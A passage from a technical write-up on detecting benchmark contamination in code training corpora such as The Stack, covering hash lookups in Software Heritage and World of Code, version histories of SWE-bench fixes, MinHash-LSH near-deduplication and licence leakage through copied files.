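| Issue text | The bug report or feature request | Nothing in the repository |
| Base commit | The project just before the fix | The commit, whose hash already works in a SWHID |
| Gold patch | The lines to remove and add | The files that result from applying the patch |
| Test patch | The same for the project's tests | The resulting test files |
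| Test names | Tests the answer has to pass | Nothing in the repository |

The base commit is the easiest part to look up, since the record contains its hash and the auditor only has to add the prefix `swh:1:rev:`. But the code at that commit is part of the question, so finding it in a training corpus doesn't mean the answer has leaked.

The audit misses the issue text completely, because GitHub keeps issues outside a project's git repository and none of the archive's five object types is an issue. This gap is serious because Zhou and colleagues attribute SWE-bench's overlap with StarCoder's training data to the GitHub issues in that data.

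An auditor could also hash the dataset's own files, as with HumanEval, but there are many of them. SWE-bench comes as the full set, smaller selections such as the 500-item SWE-bench Verified, and several versions that add project code to each task, so the same gold patch can appear in many files with different hashes.

That leaves the repaired source files. The item astropy-12907 is a good example, because its gold patch changes a single line.

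### A one-line fix in Astropy

Astropy is a Python library for astronomers. Its function `separability_matrix` calculates which outputs of a mathematical model depend on which inputs. The function gave correct results for simple combinations of models, but wrong ones when one combined model was nested inside another. Xiang, Xu and colleagues (2026) traced this error through the program in *Empowering Autonomous Debugging Agents with Efficient Dynamic Analysis*.

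The fault was in a helper function called `_cstack`, which places the tables for two parts of a model into a larger table. In the traced example, the right-hand part had two outputs, each of which depended only on its own input. Its table was therefore

```
1 0
0 1
```

`_cstack` should have copied this table. Instead it filled the space with ones:

```
1 1
1 1
```

Both outputs now seemed to depend on both inputs. The fix replaces the number 1 with the name of the table, as reproduced in *SWE-DIVE* (2026), a test of coding agents that work with simulated users:

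```
cright[-right.shape[0]:, -right.shape[1]:] = 1
cright[-right.shape[0]:, -right.shape[1]:] = right
```

The first line is the defective version and the second is the repaired one. To get the repaired file, an auditor checks out the base commit, applies the gold patch and hashes `astropy/modeling/separable.py`. The repaired file is four bytes longer and has an entirely different hash.

If this hash is in a training corpus, the corpus contains the answer. Finding the hash of the defective file does not show that, even though the two files differ in only one place. Defective copies still exist. For example, the documentation of one Astropy fork shows an old version of the file in which the line still ends in 1.

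A match for the repaired file is also limited evidence. The model would have seen the correct line among many others, with no sign that it had once been wrong and no link to the bug report. A web page that shows the issue and the patch together would probably be more useful to a model, but searching for the hash of `separable.py` can't find it. A model can also fail even when the fix is public. In one attempt by Xiang and colleagues, an agent based on the model Claude 3.7 Sonnet changed the code without understanding the cause, and the test still gave the same wrong result.

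### Later versions of the repaired file

Any later edit to the repaired file changes its hash, even if the edit has nothing to do with the bug. The edited file still contains the answer, but a search for the old hash won't find it.

This has happened to `separable.py`. In the source code that Astropy published with its documentation in June 2026, the repaired line reads:

```
cright[-right.shape[0] :, -right.shape[1] :] = right
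```

The only difference is a space before each of the two colons, which doesn't change what the program does. A copy of Astropy's documentation from April 2024 already had the new spacing. A corpus that included a copy of the project made after the change would contain the answer, but an auditor who had hashed only the file from the day of the fix would not find it.

V₀ is the defective file, V₁ is the file just after the fix, and V₂, V₃ and so on are its later versions. A corpus built from one snapshot of each repository contains whichever version was current on the day of the snapshot. Searching for the hash of V₁ finds the answer in the main repository only if the snapshot was taken between the fix and the next edit to the file.

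A file that people edit regularly is unlikely to stay unchanged between the fix and the snapshot. Suppose edits arrive at random, on average once every m months. The probability that nobody has edited the file t months after the fix is e^(−t/m). With one edit every six months on average and a snapshot taken 18 months after the fix, this is e^(−3), or about 5%. Files that nobody edits for years are much easier to find by hash.

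Forks improve the odds somewhat, because a fork made while V₁ was current and never updated still contains V₁. The Stack v2 draws on 104.2 million repositories, so it may include copies of a popular project from several stages of the project's history. But an audit that depends on outdated forks will find some items and miss others more or less by chance.

A better solution is to hash every version that retains the fix. The project's git history supplies the list:

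1. Clone the repository with its full history, including the branches for older releases.
2. List all the commits that changed the file. The command `git log --all --full-history -- astropy/modeling/separable.py` does this. Without `--full-history`, git may leave out side branches whose changes made no difference to the final file.
3. Read the file's stored hash from each commit with `git rev-parse`, followed by the commit's hash, a colon and the path.
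4. Keep the versions that contain the fix and remove repeated hashes.
5. Send the remaining hashes to the archive and compare them with the corpus's list.

The number of hashes remains manageable. Even if every SWE-bench item needed 50 file versions, the full set would come to 114,700 hashes. The archive could check them in just under an hour at Sample's rate. At 20 bytes each, they would take about 2.3 megabytes of memory while the auditor reads a corpus's list.

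A version's date isn't enough to tell whether it contains the fix, because developers may have undone the fix later or never applied it to a branch for an older release. Searching for the repaired line works for the first few versions. After that, the search has to ignore spaces, or it will miss Astropy's current file.

A text search also fails if someone has rewritten the line. In one of the conversations in *SWE-DIVE*, the simulated user asks for `cright[-right.shape[0]:, :] = right` instead, which does the same thing because `cright` has as many columns as `right`. Running the item's own tests, which fail on the defective code and pass on the repaired code, is more reliable. It is also much more work, since each old version of the project needs an environment in which it still runs.

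### What the history leaves out

The project's history contains only the versions that its own developers committed and kept. If the owner of a fork adds a comment to the repaired file, that creates a version the main repository has never contained. The same happens when another project copies the file and adjusts an import.

Many projects also combine all the commits of a proposed change into one before they accept it, so the intermediate versions may survive only in the contributor's fork. Some of those versions may already contain the fix. The file that the auditor builds from the base commit and the gold patch may also never have been on the main branch, if another developer changed the same file before the project merged the fix.

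The command above follows one path, so the list ends too early if developers move the repaired function to a different file. The auditor has to notice the move and continue with the new file. Any list is complete only up to the day the auditor made it.

If the corpus's list includes paths, as that of The Stack v2 does, the auditor can also search it for files called `astropy/modeling/separable.py`, download each different version from the archive by its identifier, and check whether it contains the fix. This also finds edited versions from forks, and the auditor doesn't need the file's history or have to predict every possible hash. It misses files that have been renamed or moved to another folder, but a hash search can still find those if their contents are unchanged, so the two searches work best together.

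Repository names can also help, because people republish benchmark items. ecosyste.ms' *astropy-astropy-14995* describes a GitHub repository devoted to a single SWE-bench item. Most files in such a repository are probably unaltered project files, so matches for them would not be evidence of a leak, but the repository's name identifies the item.

None of these searches finds a fix outside a source file. Astropy's changelog, for example, describes the repair of astropy-12907 in one sentence without code. The patch may also be in a blog post or in a file of training examples made from SWE-bench. The auditor would have to search the training text for these.

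| What is in the corpus | Result of the hash audit | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited clone of QuixBugs | Matches | Each program has its own file, and the hash ignores names |
| QuixBugs Java programs in a renamed package | Escapes | The package line differs in every file |
| HumanEval's official compressed file | Matches, if the corpus keeps binary files | The hash covers the whole package |
| HumanEval unpacked, recompressed or in Parquet | Matches only if the auditor has hashed the same package | The same problems have different bytes |
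| HumanEval solution pasted into another file | Escapes | The solution has no hash of its own |
| SWE-bench file from the day of the fix | Matches | The base commit and gold patch produce the same bytes |
| Later version from the project's own history | Matches only if the auditor has hashed that version | Every edit creates a new hash |
| Repaired file with edits made in a fork | Escapes, but a search by path can find it | The version is not in the project's history |
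| SWE-bench issue text, or a patch on a web page | Escapes | Neither is a source file in the project |

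## Tracing the files of The Stack v2 through World of Code

In January 2025, Jahanshahi and Mockus published an audit that looked up the files of The Stack v2 by hash in the World of Code database. They were searching for bugs and licence problems, but a search for benchmark items would use the same lookup, and their results show how it works on a real training corpus.

### World of Code and its maps

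Researchers at the University of Tennessee run World of Code, a database that, like Software Heritage, copies public git repositories and stores each distinct object once. Ma, Dey and colleagues (2020), in *World of Code*, estimated that separate copies of all the repositories would fill more than 1.5 petabytes. The database held their 18 billion distinct objects in a little over 120 terabytes.

Software Heritage exists mainly to preserve code, whereas World of Code exists to trace relationships between files, commits, projects and authors. It does this with precomputed tables called maps. Five of them matter for an audit:

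- `b2tac` leads from a file version to every commit that created it, with the time and author.
- `b2fa` gives only the earliest of these commits.
- `b2ob` and `ob2b` lead from a file version to the versions before and after it.
- `Ptb2Pt` covers files that occur in several projects. It names the project with the earliest commit as the originator and lists the projects that committed the file later.

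World of Code's tutorial demonstrates the maps on a copyright notice from the FreeBSD operating system. The file was first committed on 31 December 2003 and appears in 1,719 repositories.

To build the maps, a program compares each commit's directories with those of the preceding commit and keeps only the files that changed, so a commit is linked to the file versions it introduced rather than to every file in the project at the time. In 2020 this produced 40.7 billion links for 7.9 billion files, or about five per file. The flat index that Rousseau and colleagues calculated for Software Heritage would have needed more than 2,000 per file. An auditor loses little without the extra links, because the commit that introduced a file is enough to find the repositories that contain it.

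### Matching the corpus to its public history

Jahanshahi and Mockus took the git hashes from a "full" list of 582.9 million files and from the smallest, most heavily filtered list, which has 87.2 million. BigCode's complete collection has 3.28 billion files, so "full" here probably means the larger of the two filtered training sets. The smallest list should be a subset of the full one, but only 26% of the files in the smallest list were also in the full list. An auditor would need to resolve such a mismatch before concluding that a model had or hadn't been trained on a file.

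*An Overview of a Petabyte-Scale Infrastructure for Open-Source Software Ecosystem Analysis* (Polishchuk and Skidan, 2026) reports 19.6 billion file versions in the May 2024 release of World of Code, which the audit used. Jahanshahi and Mockus counted 26 billion. Even the lower figure is about 34 times the full list.

The matching needs only the files' hashes. Ma and colleagues found that a single thread can check about 170,000 hashes a second for presence in the database, so the full list would take about an hour. Following the maps is slower. For more than 200,000 items, World of Code's tutorial recommends reading the maps from start to finish as sorted text files. If the corpus's list is also sorted by hash, a program can go through both together and read each only once.

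For most of their counts, the researchers used a sample of one file in 128, chosen by hash. World of Code already splits its storage into 128 parts by the first seven bits of the hash, so one part would make a random sample. The sample from the full list had 4,553,119 files, within 0.03% of an exact 128th. A benchmark audit can't sample this way, because only about one of QuixBugs's 120 files would be included.

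| | Full list | Smallest list |
|---|---|---|
| Files | 582.9 million | 87.2 million |
| No commit found | 2.5% | 2.4% |
| First version, with no predecessor | 61.8% | 55.3% |
| Has a newer version | 17.3% | 10.2% |
| Occurs in more than one project | 15.5% | 11.3% |
| Recorded origin differs from earliest project (share of files in more than one project) | 67.4% | 61.8% |

The 2.5% of files without a commit may come from code whose history isn't public, or from gaps in World of Code. The low figure is encouraging for benchmark audits, because an exact copy of a file from The Stack v2 will nearly always have a traceable history. The Stack v2 got its files from GitHub, so the figure is weaker evidence about code hosted elsewhere.

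### Outdated files and known vulnerabilities

About 101 million files, or 17.3%, have a newer version. A file has a newer version if a commit in any public repository changed it, so the newer version isn't necessarily better. To identify fixes, Jahanshahi and Mockus searched the commit messages for words such as "fix", "bug", "issue", "patch" and "error". By this test, fixes had changed 17.3% of the updated files, which is the same percentage by coincidence.

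This second percentage is only a rough estimate because it comes from a sample of commits, not files, and a file changed in many repositories is more likely to be included. The sampled commits had changed 5.07 million files. Multiplied by 128, that would be 649 million, more than the full list contains, so the same files must recur across many commits. Widely copied files therefore count for too much in the estimate. The sample also causes an error in the other direction, because a file counts as unfixed if the commit that repaired it wasn't sampled.

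Identifying bug fixes by keywords in commit messages also introduces errors. When the researchers read 20 randomly chosen "fix" commits, three were not clearly bug fixes. With such a small sample, the true share of false positives could be anywhere from about 3% to 38%. The researchers didn't estimate how many bug fixes the keywords miss.

The figures for known vulnerabilities are firmer because they cover the whole smallest list and rely on CVE numbers, the distinctive codes given to publicly catalogued vulnerabilities. Developers often mention a vulnerability's CVE number when they fix it. Commits that mentioned these numbers later changed 19,944 files on the smallest list and covered 6,947 different vulnerabilities. However, a file changed in one of these commits may not have been the faulty one, and the figures leave out fixes that don't mention a CVE number.

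The keyword problems don't affect a benchmark audit, because the auditor already knows which commit contains the gold patch. The age of the corpus's files matters more for benchmarks. The median date of the commits that produced newer versions of them was June 2020, almost four years before The Stack v2 came out. Old versions evidently survive in training data long after newer ones replace them, presumably in forks and abandoned copies. A corpus is therefore more likely to contain a SWE-bench file exactly as it was on the day of the fix, but also more likely to contain the defective version.

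### How wrong origins let restrictively licensed code in

The Stack v2 records the repository each file was collected from. For files that appeared in more than one project, Jahanshahi and Mockus compared this repository with the project that had the earliest commit. The two differed for 60.9 million of the 90.3 million files in the full list.

Copying a file between repositories can hide its original licence. BigCode accepts code under permissive licences, which allow almost any reuse, and code for which it finds no licence. It excludes restrictive licences such as the GPL, under which anyone who distributes a modified version has to release it under the same terms. A file from a GPL project may have no licence notice of its own. If somebody copies it into a repository with no licence, nothing in the new repository shows where it came from, and BigCode's rules allow it. The same happens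 if they copy it into a repository under the permissive MIT licence, although they had no right to change the terms.

The licences in The Stack v2 and at the presumed origin were of the same kind for 63% of the files with differing origins. The other 22.5 million divide as follows:

| Licence in The Stack v2 | Licence at the presumed origin | Files in the full list |
|---|---|---|
| Permissive | None found | 10.3 million |
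| None found | Permissive | 9.3 million |
| None found | Restrictive | 1.9 million |
| Permissive | Restrictive | 1.0 million |

About 2.9 million files, or one in 200, therefore seem to come from restrictively licensed projects. The filter worked for the great majority of files, but a benchmark whose developers rely on restrictive licences to keep it out of training data could still leak through copies. The 10.3 million files in the top row are a legal problem too, because code without a licence is under full copyright by default. According to *Fresh Data for Coding Models*, the training set of The Stack v3, the dataset's 2026 successor, still includes files for which no licence was found.

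The figure of 2.9 million is uncertain. Jahanshahi and Mockus assigned each file the licence of its whole project, although single files can have their own. An author may also have legally published the same file twice under different licences. Chance matches between very small files are another source of error. Ma and colleagues describe a separate comparison of software ecosystems in which researchers discarded very small files for this reason. Jahanshahi and Mockus mention no such step.

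Later work from the group extends the search for copies from one dataset to public code as a whole. In *Ensuring Open Source Integrity*, Jahanshahi, Vasilescu and Mockus (2026) found 1.8 billion pairs of projects in which one had a file that the other had committed earlier. They judged 39.4% of the pairs to be at risk of breaking a licence. In a sample of about 57,000 high-risk pairs, the projects' declared dependencies revealed only 2.43% of the reuse. To separate deliberate copying from coincidence, they also analysed pairs with at least ten files in common. An auditor could use a similar threshold to decide whether a repository has copied a benchmark like QuixBugs.

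### Using the maps to find benchmark files

After an auditor finds benchmark files in the list of The Stack v2, `b2tac` shows when and where each one appeared. The recorded repository is often only one of several that hold a file, so searching for the benchmark's repository by name could easily miss a copy that a hash search would find.

World of Code would be most useful for collecting the later versions of a repaired SWE-bench file. The map `ob2b` draws on the commits of all the repositories in the database, so it includes edits that were made in forks and are missing from the project's own history. The auditor would look up the newer versions of the repaired file, then the newer versions of those, and so on until nothing new turned up.

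Reid, Eng and colleagues (2021), in *Tracing Vulnerable Code Lineage*, tried this with three security fixes. For each, they collected the versions before and after the fix and looked for projects whose latest commit contained any of them. One of the fixes, in the hardware emulator QEMU, changed a single line, much like the Astropy repair in SWE-bench.

| Project | Old version still present | Fixed version present | Neither |
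|---|---|---|---|
| RIOT | 1,113 | 1 | 950 |
| QEMU | 3,767 | 21 | 2,361 |
| LZ4 | 36,284 | 12,042 | 7,443 |

The last column contains projects that once had a vulnerable version but now have no version known to be either vulnerable or fixed. They make up 13% of the projects for LZ4, 38% for QEMU and 46% for RIOT. Some of these projects may have deleted the file. Others made their own changes to the old version, and the maps don't show whether those changes include the fix. A benchmark auditor would have to open these versions to check.

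The chain of versions breaks if a developer edits a copied file before committing it for the first time. World of Code has no measure of similarity that would link the edited copy to the original, so it records the copy as a new file without a predecessor, even if the only difference is an added comment. The 15.5% of files found in several projects therefore understates how much copying there is, and some of the 61.8% that count as first versions are probably edited copies.

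Hashing fragments instead of whole files avoids part of this problem. In *Model See, Model Do?*, Al-Kaswan, Spiess and colleagues (2026) searched The Stack v2 for 16,899 pairs of bugs and fixes from ManySStuBs4J, a benchmark of one-line errors in Java. They used Data Portraits, a tool that divides each corpus file into consecutive blocks of 50 characters, ignoring spaces and line breaks, and stores a compact trace of each block's hash. The tool then checks every run of 50 characters in the auditor's search text against these traces. A copied passage of at least 99 characters must contain a complete block, wherever the blocks begin, so the researchers extended shorter lines to that length with surrounding code.

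Neither the bug nor the fix turned up for 67% of the pairs. When only one did, it was more often the fix. Old versions were far more common in the results for QEMU and RIOT, but the two sets of results are not directly comparable, because Reid and colleagues counted projects, while Al-Kaswan and colleagues checked only whether a version occurred at least once.

Fragment hashes can also give wrong results. A 50-character block always covers the middle of a 99-character passage, but it can miss a change near the end of the line. The tool may then report both versions as present when the corpus contains only one. An edit in the surrounding code can also keep the tool from finding an unchanged line.

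Al-Kaswan and colleagues also found that the models reproduced the buggy lines in this code far more often than the fixes. They reproduced a bug even more often if it had been in their training data, whereas training on the fix helped only slightly. So finding a repaired file in a corpus is weak evidence that a model can reproduce the repair.

### Dates and access

World of Code uses only commit dates to decide which project came first, and these dates can be badly wrong. The documentation for its Python library, *woc*, includes an example that looks up a file containing only `Hello, World!`. The earliest commit is dated 19:25 on 31 December 1999 and belongs to a repository of scripts for the BeagleBoard, a small computer that first went on sale in 2008. If that time is local to the Tennessee servers, it corresponds to 00:25 UTC on 1 January 2000, so the date probably comes from a board whose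 clock had reset. An error like this makes a later copy look like the original, so some of the 60.9 million apparently wrong origins in The Stack v2 may be right.

An auditor can partly avoid the problem by using World of Code's older releases, which remain available. A file in the May 2023 release was public by then, whatever the date on its commit. But the previous release is from November 2021, so this method can leave the date uncertain by a year and a half. Software Heritage's visit dates are usually more precise.

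The database is also out of date. Polishchuk and Skidan note that in April 2026 the latest public release still dated from August 2024, so it can't show how newer benchmarks have spread. But the database is easier to query than Software Heritage's provenance service. Anyone can look up hashes online without a server account, within a per-minute request limit, and a benchmark with a few hundred files needs few requests.

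## How The Stack removes duplicates, and what that does to an audit

Looking up a benchmark file by hash works only if the corpus still contains that exact file. Developers of code corpora remove files that are merely similar to others, and they often change the text of the files they keep. The three versions of The Stack handle these steps differently, so the same search can succeed in one and fail in another.

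### Three versions from three sources

BigCode built the first version of The Stack by cloning repositories from GitHub between November 2021 and June 2022. Kocetkov, Li and colleagues (2022) report in *The Stack* that the 137 million repositories contained 51.76 billion files, but only 5.28 billion distinct ones, so each distinct file occurred about ten times on average. BigCode identified exact duplicates by their git hashes and stored each file once. Removing these duplicates does not harm a hash audit, because the remaining copy has the same hash as the others.

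For the second version of The Stack, BigCode used Software Heritage's graph as of 6 September 2023 (Lozhkov, Li and colleagues, 2024, *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2*). BigCode took the latest archived commit on the main branch of every GitHub repository and kept only one repository for each top directory hash. An unedited clone of a benchmark can therefore be in the dataset under an unexpected owner's name.

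Hugging Face released the third version in July 2026, after crawling GitHub directly. According to Hugging Face's *The Stack v3*, the crawl found 43.9 billion file entries in 224 million repositories. The dataset contains the text of about 15.6 billion of these. The rest are mostly binary files, files over 5 megabytes and files in no recognised language. The crawler took one snapshot of each repository and skipped forks with fewer than five stars. Outdated forks are one place where a SWE-bench file survives exactly as it was on the day of the fix, so these unchanged copies should be rarer in version 3.

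| | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | GitHub clones, to June 2022 | Software Heritage, to September 2023 | GitHub crawl, to August 2025 |
| Full size | 6.4 TB | 67.5 TB | 113.7 TB |
| Size without near-duplicates | 2.9 TB | 32.1 TB | 99.3 TB |
| Published as | Text | Identifiers | Text |
| File identifier | Git hash | Git hash | Plain SHA-1 of the text in UTF-8 |
| Removal of benchmark items | Only for repeated experiments | From StarCoder2's training data, for five benchmarks | No such step listed |

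### Whether benchmark items were removed

Version 1 of The Stack contained prompts from the HumanEval benchmark. After training several small models, Kocetkov and colleagues searched their Python data for the exact text of benchmark prompts and found HumanEval prompts in 336 permissively licensed files. Removing near-duplicates reduced that number by only 13%, to 292, although it removed 38.6% of permissively licensed files across all languages.

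The researchers deleted the contaminated files only so they could repeat two of their experiments. The changelog in Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for The Stack* lists later changes to licences, languages and deduplication, but no removal of benchmark items. Deleting the files had little effect on the results. With 100 attempts per problem, one model's HumanEval score fell from 37.0% to 36.0%, and the other's rose from 44.0% to 45.5%. The models had only 350 million parameters, and the researchers suspected that such small models memorise little. But in *Large-scale Near-deduplication Behind BigCode*, Mou (2023) recalls that BigCode had to retrain its code models because someone had published HumanEval in a GitHub repository.

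For StarCoder2, Lozhkov and colleagues removed files containing any of the following:

- function descriptions or solutions from HumanEval or MBPP
- function descriptions from APPS
- questions from GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems
- prompts from DS-1000, a set of data science tasks

The benchmark filter ignored spaces and line breaks when comparing texts, so reformatting alone no longer hid a copy. But it did not check for QuixBugs or SWE-bench. If a file with a HumanEval solution is in the full version 2 of The Stack but missing from the training sets, this filter may be the reason.

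Hugging Face's description of version 3's training set lists the processing stages, and none of them removes benchmark items. The crawl ended years after HumanEval and QuixBugs came out, so an auditor should expect to find copies of both. Developers who train on open data can filter it themselves. *Curating 25 Trillion Tokens for LLM Pretraining* (Held, 2026) describes how the Marin project combined 152 open datasets, removed duplicates across all of them, and then deleted every document that shared a 13-word sequence with a benchmark.

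### How MinHash-LSH finds near-duplicates

All three versions use MinHash-LSH to find near-duplicates. The second part of the name stands for locality-sensitive hashing, a way of sorting similar items into the same group. It takes five steps:

1. Split each file into tokens, which here are words, names and numbers. Every run of five consecutive tokens is a "shingle".
2. Apply a hash function to all the shingles in a file and keep only the smallest result. Repeat this with many different functions. The Stack uses 256, which gives each file a signature of 256 numbers.
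3. Cut the signature into b bands of r numbers each.
4. Treat two files as a candidate pair if all the numbers agree in at least one band.
5. Join the pairs into clusters and keep one file from each.

Under a random hash function, each shingle that occurs in either of two files is equally likely to have the smallest value. If the shingle with the smallest value occurs in both files, their signatures contain the same number at the position for that hash function. Otherwise the numbers differ. The probability of a match is therefore the number of shared shingles divided by the number of distinct shingles in the two files combined, which is the Jaccard similarity.

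Mou's example uses shingles of three words and signatures of five numbers. The sentence "Deduplication is so much fun!" has three shingles. "Deduplication is so much fun and easy!" has the same three and two more, so the sentences share three of five distinct shingles, a similarity of 0.6. The two sentences' signatures agree at four of five positions, which gives an estimate of 0.8. Five numbers are too few for a good estimate. With 256 numbers, the typical error near a similarity of 0.7 is about 0.03.

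Mou then uses two bands of two numbers and ignores the fifth number. The two sentences match in the first band but not the second. One matching band is enough to make them a candidate pair. A program can find such pairs by grouping files by the content of each band, without comparing every file with every other.

The chance that two files become a candidate pair depends on their similarity s. One number agrees with probability s, and all r numbers in a band agree with probability s^r. The band therefore fails to match with probability 1 − s^r, and all b bands fail with probability (1 − s^r)^b. The probability of at least one matching band is

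P = 1 − (1 − s^r)^b

Putting more numbers in each band makes a chance match less likely, and using more bands gives similar files more opportunities to match. A signature of 256 numbers can be divided into 25 bands of 10. The table compares this division with the 17 bands of 15 in *UltraData-Code* (2026), another large code corpus.

| Similarity | 25 bands of 10 | 17 bands of 15 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 2% | under 0.1% |
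| 0.66 | 33% | 3% |
| 0.73 | 67% | 14% |
| 0.80 | 94% | 46% |
| 0.90 | over 99.9% | 98% |

A threshold of 0.7 is therefore approximate. With 25 bands of 10, the method misses a third of the pairs with a similarity of 0.73 and accepts a third of those with 0.66. A program can remove the wrongly accepted pairs by checking each candidate pair's similarity. BigCode did so at first, with a threshold of 0.85 and single words instead of shingles. Mou explains that the project later changed to five-token shingles and a threshold of 0.7, and stopped checking because models performed better when all the candidates were treated as duplicates. Version 3 checks again, but it compares the signatures, so small errors remain.

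### How many edits separate a copy from the original

A file of 100 tokens has 96 shingles of five. If someone changes a token in the middle, the five shingles that contain it disappear and five new ones replace them. The two files then share 91 shingles out of 101. If k changes are at least five tokens apart and no shingle occurs twice, the similarity is (96 − 5k)/(96 + 5k):

| Changed tokens | Shared shingles | All shingles | Similarity |
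|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91 | 101 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 86 | 106 | 0.81 |
| 3 | 81 | 111 | 0.73 |
| 4 | 76 | 116 | 0.66 |

The fourth change takes the copy below 0.7. Renaming a variable that occurs four times can be enough.

Shorter files fall below the similarity threshold after fewer changes. A file of 1,000 tokens stays above it with up to 35 such changes, but a single change to a file of 30 tokens lowers the similarity to 21/31, or about 0.68, which is below the threshold. Many benchmark solutions are short, so lightly edited copies of them can survive near-deduplication as separate files.

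Added text has a similar effect. A notice at the top of the file removes none of the old shingles, but creates a new one for each token it contains. With 41 added tokens, the similarity to the 100-token original is 96/137, just above 0.7, and one more token brings it below. The full text of a common licence is easily long enough to do this.

Near-deduplication ignores spaces, line endings and punctuation if the program splits files into words as intended, so it groups many of the copies that a hash search can't match.

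Pennino, Gurioli and colleagues (2026) provide evidence in *SWHForest* that renamed code gets through deduplication. They studied Stack-Edu, a selection of educational files from version 2, and gave each function or class a fingerprint of its grammatical structure that ignores names and values. In a sample of 100,000 Python and JavaScript files, they looked at structures that recurred more than 100 times. About 73% of the definitions with these structures differed from one another in names or values. Of these, 88% had a similarity below 0.7 to every other definition in their group, with a median of 0.32. But these are single definitions, whereas The Stack compares whole files. The researchers also checked 60 pairs by hand, and all were routine code, such as functions that return a stored value, which different people can easily write independently. The result shows how much renaming lowers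 the similarity, but not how often people copy and disguise code.

### Which version of a benchmark file remains

Near-deduplication can keep a benchmark question and remove its answer, or the reverse. Suppose a QuixBugs program has about 100 tokens and the fix changes one of them. The defective and corrected versions then have a similarity of 0.90 and are likely to end up in the same cluster. If the bug is a `<` that should be `<=`, the two files have the same tokens, so their similarity is 1 and the training set will contain only one of them.

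For version 2, BigCode kept the file from the repository with the most stars and forks, breaking ties by latest commit date. The buggy and corrected versions of a QuixBugs program come from the same repository, so this rule doesn't determine which one is kept. A complete clone in the full dataset may therefore contribute the buggy version of some programs and the corrected version of others to the training data. Because finding a clone in the full dataset doesn't show that the model saw both versions, an auditor should check all 80 Python hashes against the training list itself.

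For SWE-bench, the rule tends to keep later versions of files. The fix in Astropy's `separable.py` changes one token. In a file of 1,000 tokens, the versions before and after such a change have a similarity of 0.99, so the defective file, the repaired file and many of the later versions belong in one cluster. The official repository usually has the most stars, and its copy is the version that was current at the snapshot. Hashing all the later versions is therefore even more important when auditing a deduplicated corpus.

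If an auditor finds a hash in the full list but not in the training list, the exact file was left out of the training set. Near-deduplication is one possible reason, but Lozhkov and colleagues also reduced Java and JavaScript to keep these languages from dominating. The deduplicated dataset had 154 million Java files, and the largest training set had 62 million. For Python, the numbers were 56.9 million and 56.2 million. A missing Java file is therefore much weaker evidence that the training set contains a near-copy than a missing Python file is.

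Versions 2 and 3 also filter data files, removing JSON files with more than 512 lines. An unpacked HumanEval file, with one problem on each of its 164 lines, is short enough to pass, but a file with MBPP's 974 tasks on separate lines is too long.

Unlike The Stack, *UltraData-Code* keeps half of each cluster, rounded up, so five of ten near-copies of a benchmark file would remain. A file that exactly matches the benchmark's hash is therefore more likely to survive, but the model also trains on the item more often.

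### A fault in The Stack v2

Version 2 also lost files that were not near-duplicates. *Fresh Data for Coding Models* reports that the developers discovered the bug responsible while building version 3. The pattern that splits files into tokens was reportedly faulty and produced mostly empty shingles, which made different files look alike.

This can happen if, for example, a program splits text at letters instead of at the spaces and punctuation between words, though the actual pattern may have been different. The program then discards the words and compares only what stood between them. The line `total = price` becomes five empty pieces, an equals sign with its spaces, and five more empty pieces, and the line `count = limit` gives the same result.

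When near-deduplication works properly, it removes a file only if a similar one stays in the dataset. In version 2, the file that stayed may have been unrelated to the benchmark. So if a benchmark item's hash is in the full list but not in the deduplicated one, the auditor can't assume that the training data contained a near-copy of the item.

We can't tell from the sizes of the datasets how many files were lost because of the fault. Near-deduplication removed 52% of version 2 by volume and only 13% of version 3, but it also removed 55% of version 1, so the gap between versions 2 and 3 doesn't establish that the fault had a large effect. Version 3 checks candidate pairs, which version 2 apparently did not, but it also left out most forks before this step and so probably had fewer near-copies to remove.

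### From a hash to the file that remains

Version 3 makes it possible to find out which file took the place of another. Its full release keeps all the near-duplicates and gives each file the number of its cluster. An auditor can use these numbers as follows:

1. Compute the benchmark file's identifier and look it up in the full release.
2. Read the cluster number.
3. List all the other files with that number.
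4. Look up their identifiers in the training set.
5. Open the file that remains and check whether it contains the benchmark item.

The full release is too large for most auditors to download, but its files are sorted by language. For a Python benchmark, the auditor can skip the other languages and read only the columns with identifiers and cluster numbers. Each file's entry also lists every repository in the dataset that contains the file.

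The last step is necessary because a cluster can contain files that have little in common. Suppose A is a file of 100 tokens, B differs from it in three places, and C differs from B in three other places. A and B have a similarity of 0.73, as do B and C. Both pairs are above the threshold, so all three files can end up in one cluster. But A and C differ in six places, and their similarity is 66/126, or 0.52. Longer chains can join files that share no shingles. Checking every pair doesn't prevent this, because each link in the chain may be correct.

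The Stack keeps one file from each cluster of near-duplicates, choosing first by the repository's stars, then by its forks, then by whether its licence is permissive, and finally by its age. None of these criteria measures how similar a file is to the others in its cluster. If the cluster contains a benchmark file, the remaining file could be the original, a later version with the same answer, or a program someone developed from the original that no longer contains the answer.

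Sometimes no file from a cluster remains, because Hugging Face keeps one file per cluster and then applies its quality filters. If the chosen file has a line of more than 1,000 characters, for instance, the filters remove it, and nothing indicates that another file from the cluster replaces it. Files with fewer than five tokens have no cluster number, because the program doesn't compare them.

The cluster also leaves out copies with too many edits. A copy of a 100-token solution with four renamed variables may have its own cluster number, in which case an auditor who searches the original's cluster will not find it.

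### Different identifiers for the same file

An auditor can't use the same hashes for all three versions. Versions 1 and 2 contain git hashes, while version 3 uses plain SHA-1, without git's prefix. The difference is easy to overlook because versions 2 and 3 both have a column called `content_id`, and both contain 40 hexadecimal characters. For a file with the words `hello world` and a final line break, the two values are:

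| Dataset | Input | Value of `content_id` |
|---|---|---|
| Version 2 | Git's prefix and the original bytes | `3b18e512…` |
| Version 3 | The text in UTF-8 | `22596363…` |

An auditor who has the file can compute both values. Someone who has only git hashes has to look up the plain SHA-1 values elsewhere, for instance in Software Heritage's database.

Even the plain SHA-1 of the original file may not match, because Hugging Face converts every text to UTF-8 before computing the hash. The hash stays the same if the file contains only ASCII characters, as most benchmark programs do. But if a file contains accented letters in Latin-1, the conversion changes its hash, so the auditor has to convert the file in the same way before hashing it. When a file is not valid UTF-8, a program guesses the original encoding, and a wrong guess produces different text and a different hash.

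The crawler discards any file with a null byte as binary. This excludes English text in UTF-16, an encoding that some Windows programs use, because it has a null byte next to every letter. Windows line endings survive the conversion, and one of the example files that Hugging Face shows still has them.

Version 2 avoids the encoding problem because its identifiers refer to the original files in the archive. BigCode lists each file's original encoding in a separate column, and users convert the file after downloading it. A match therefore identifies the original file, but not the exact text StarCoder2 was trained on.

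### Redacted files and notebooks

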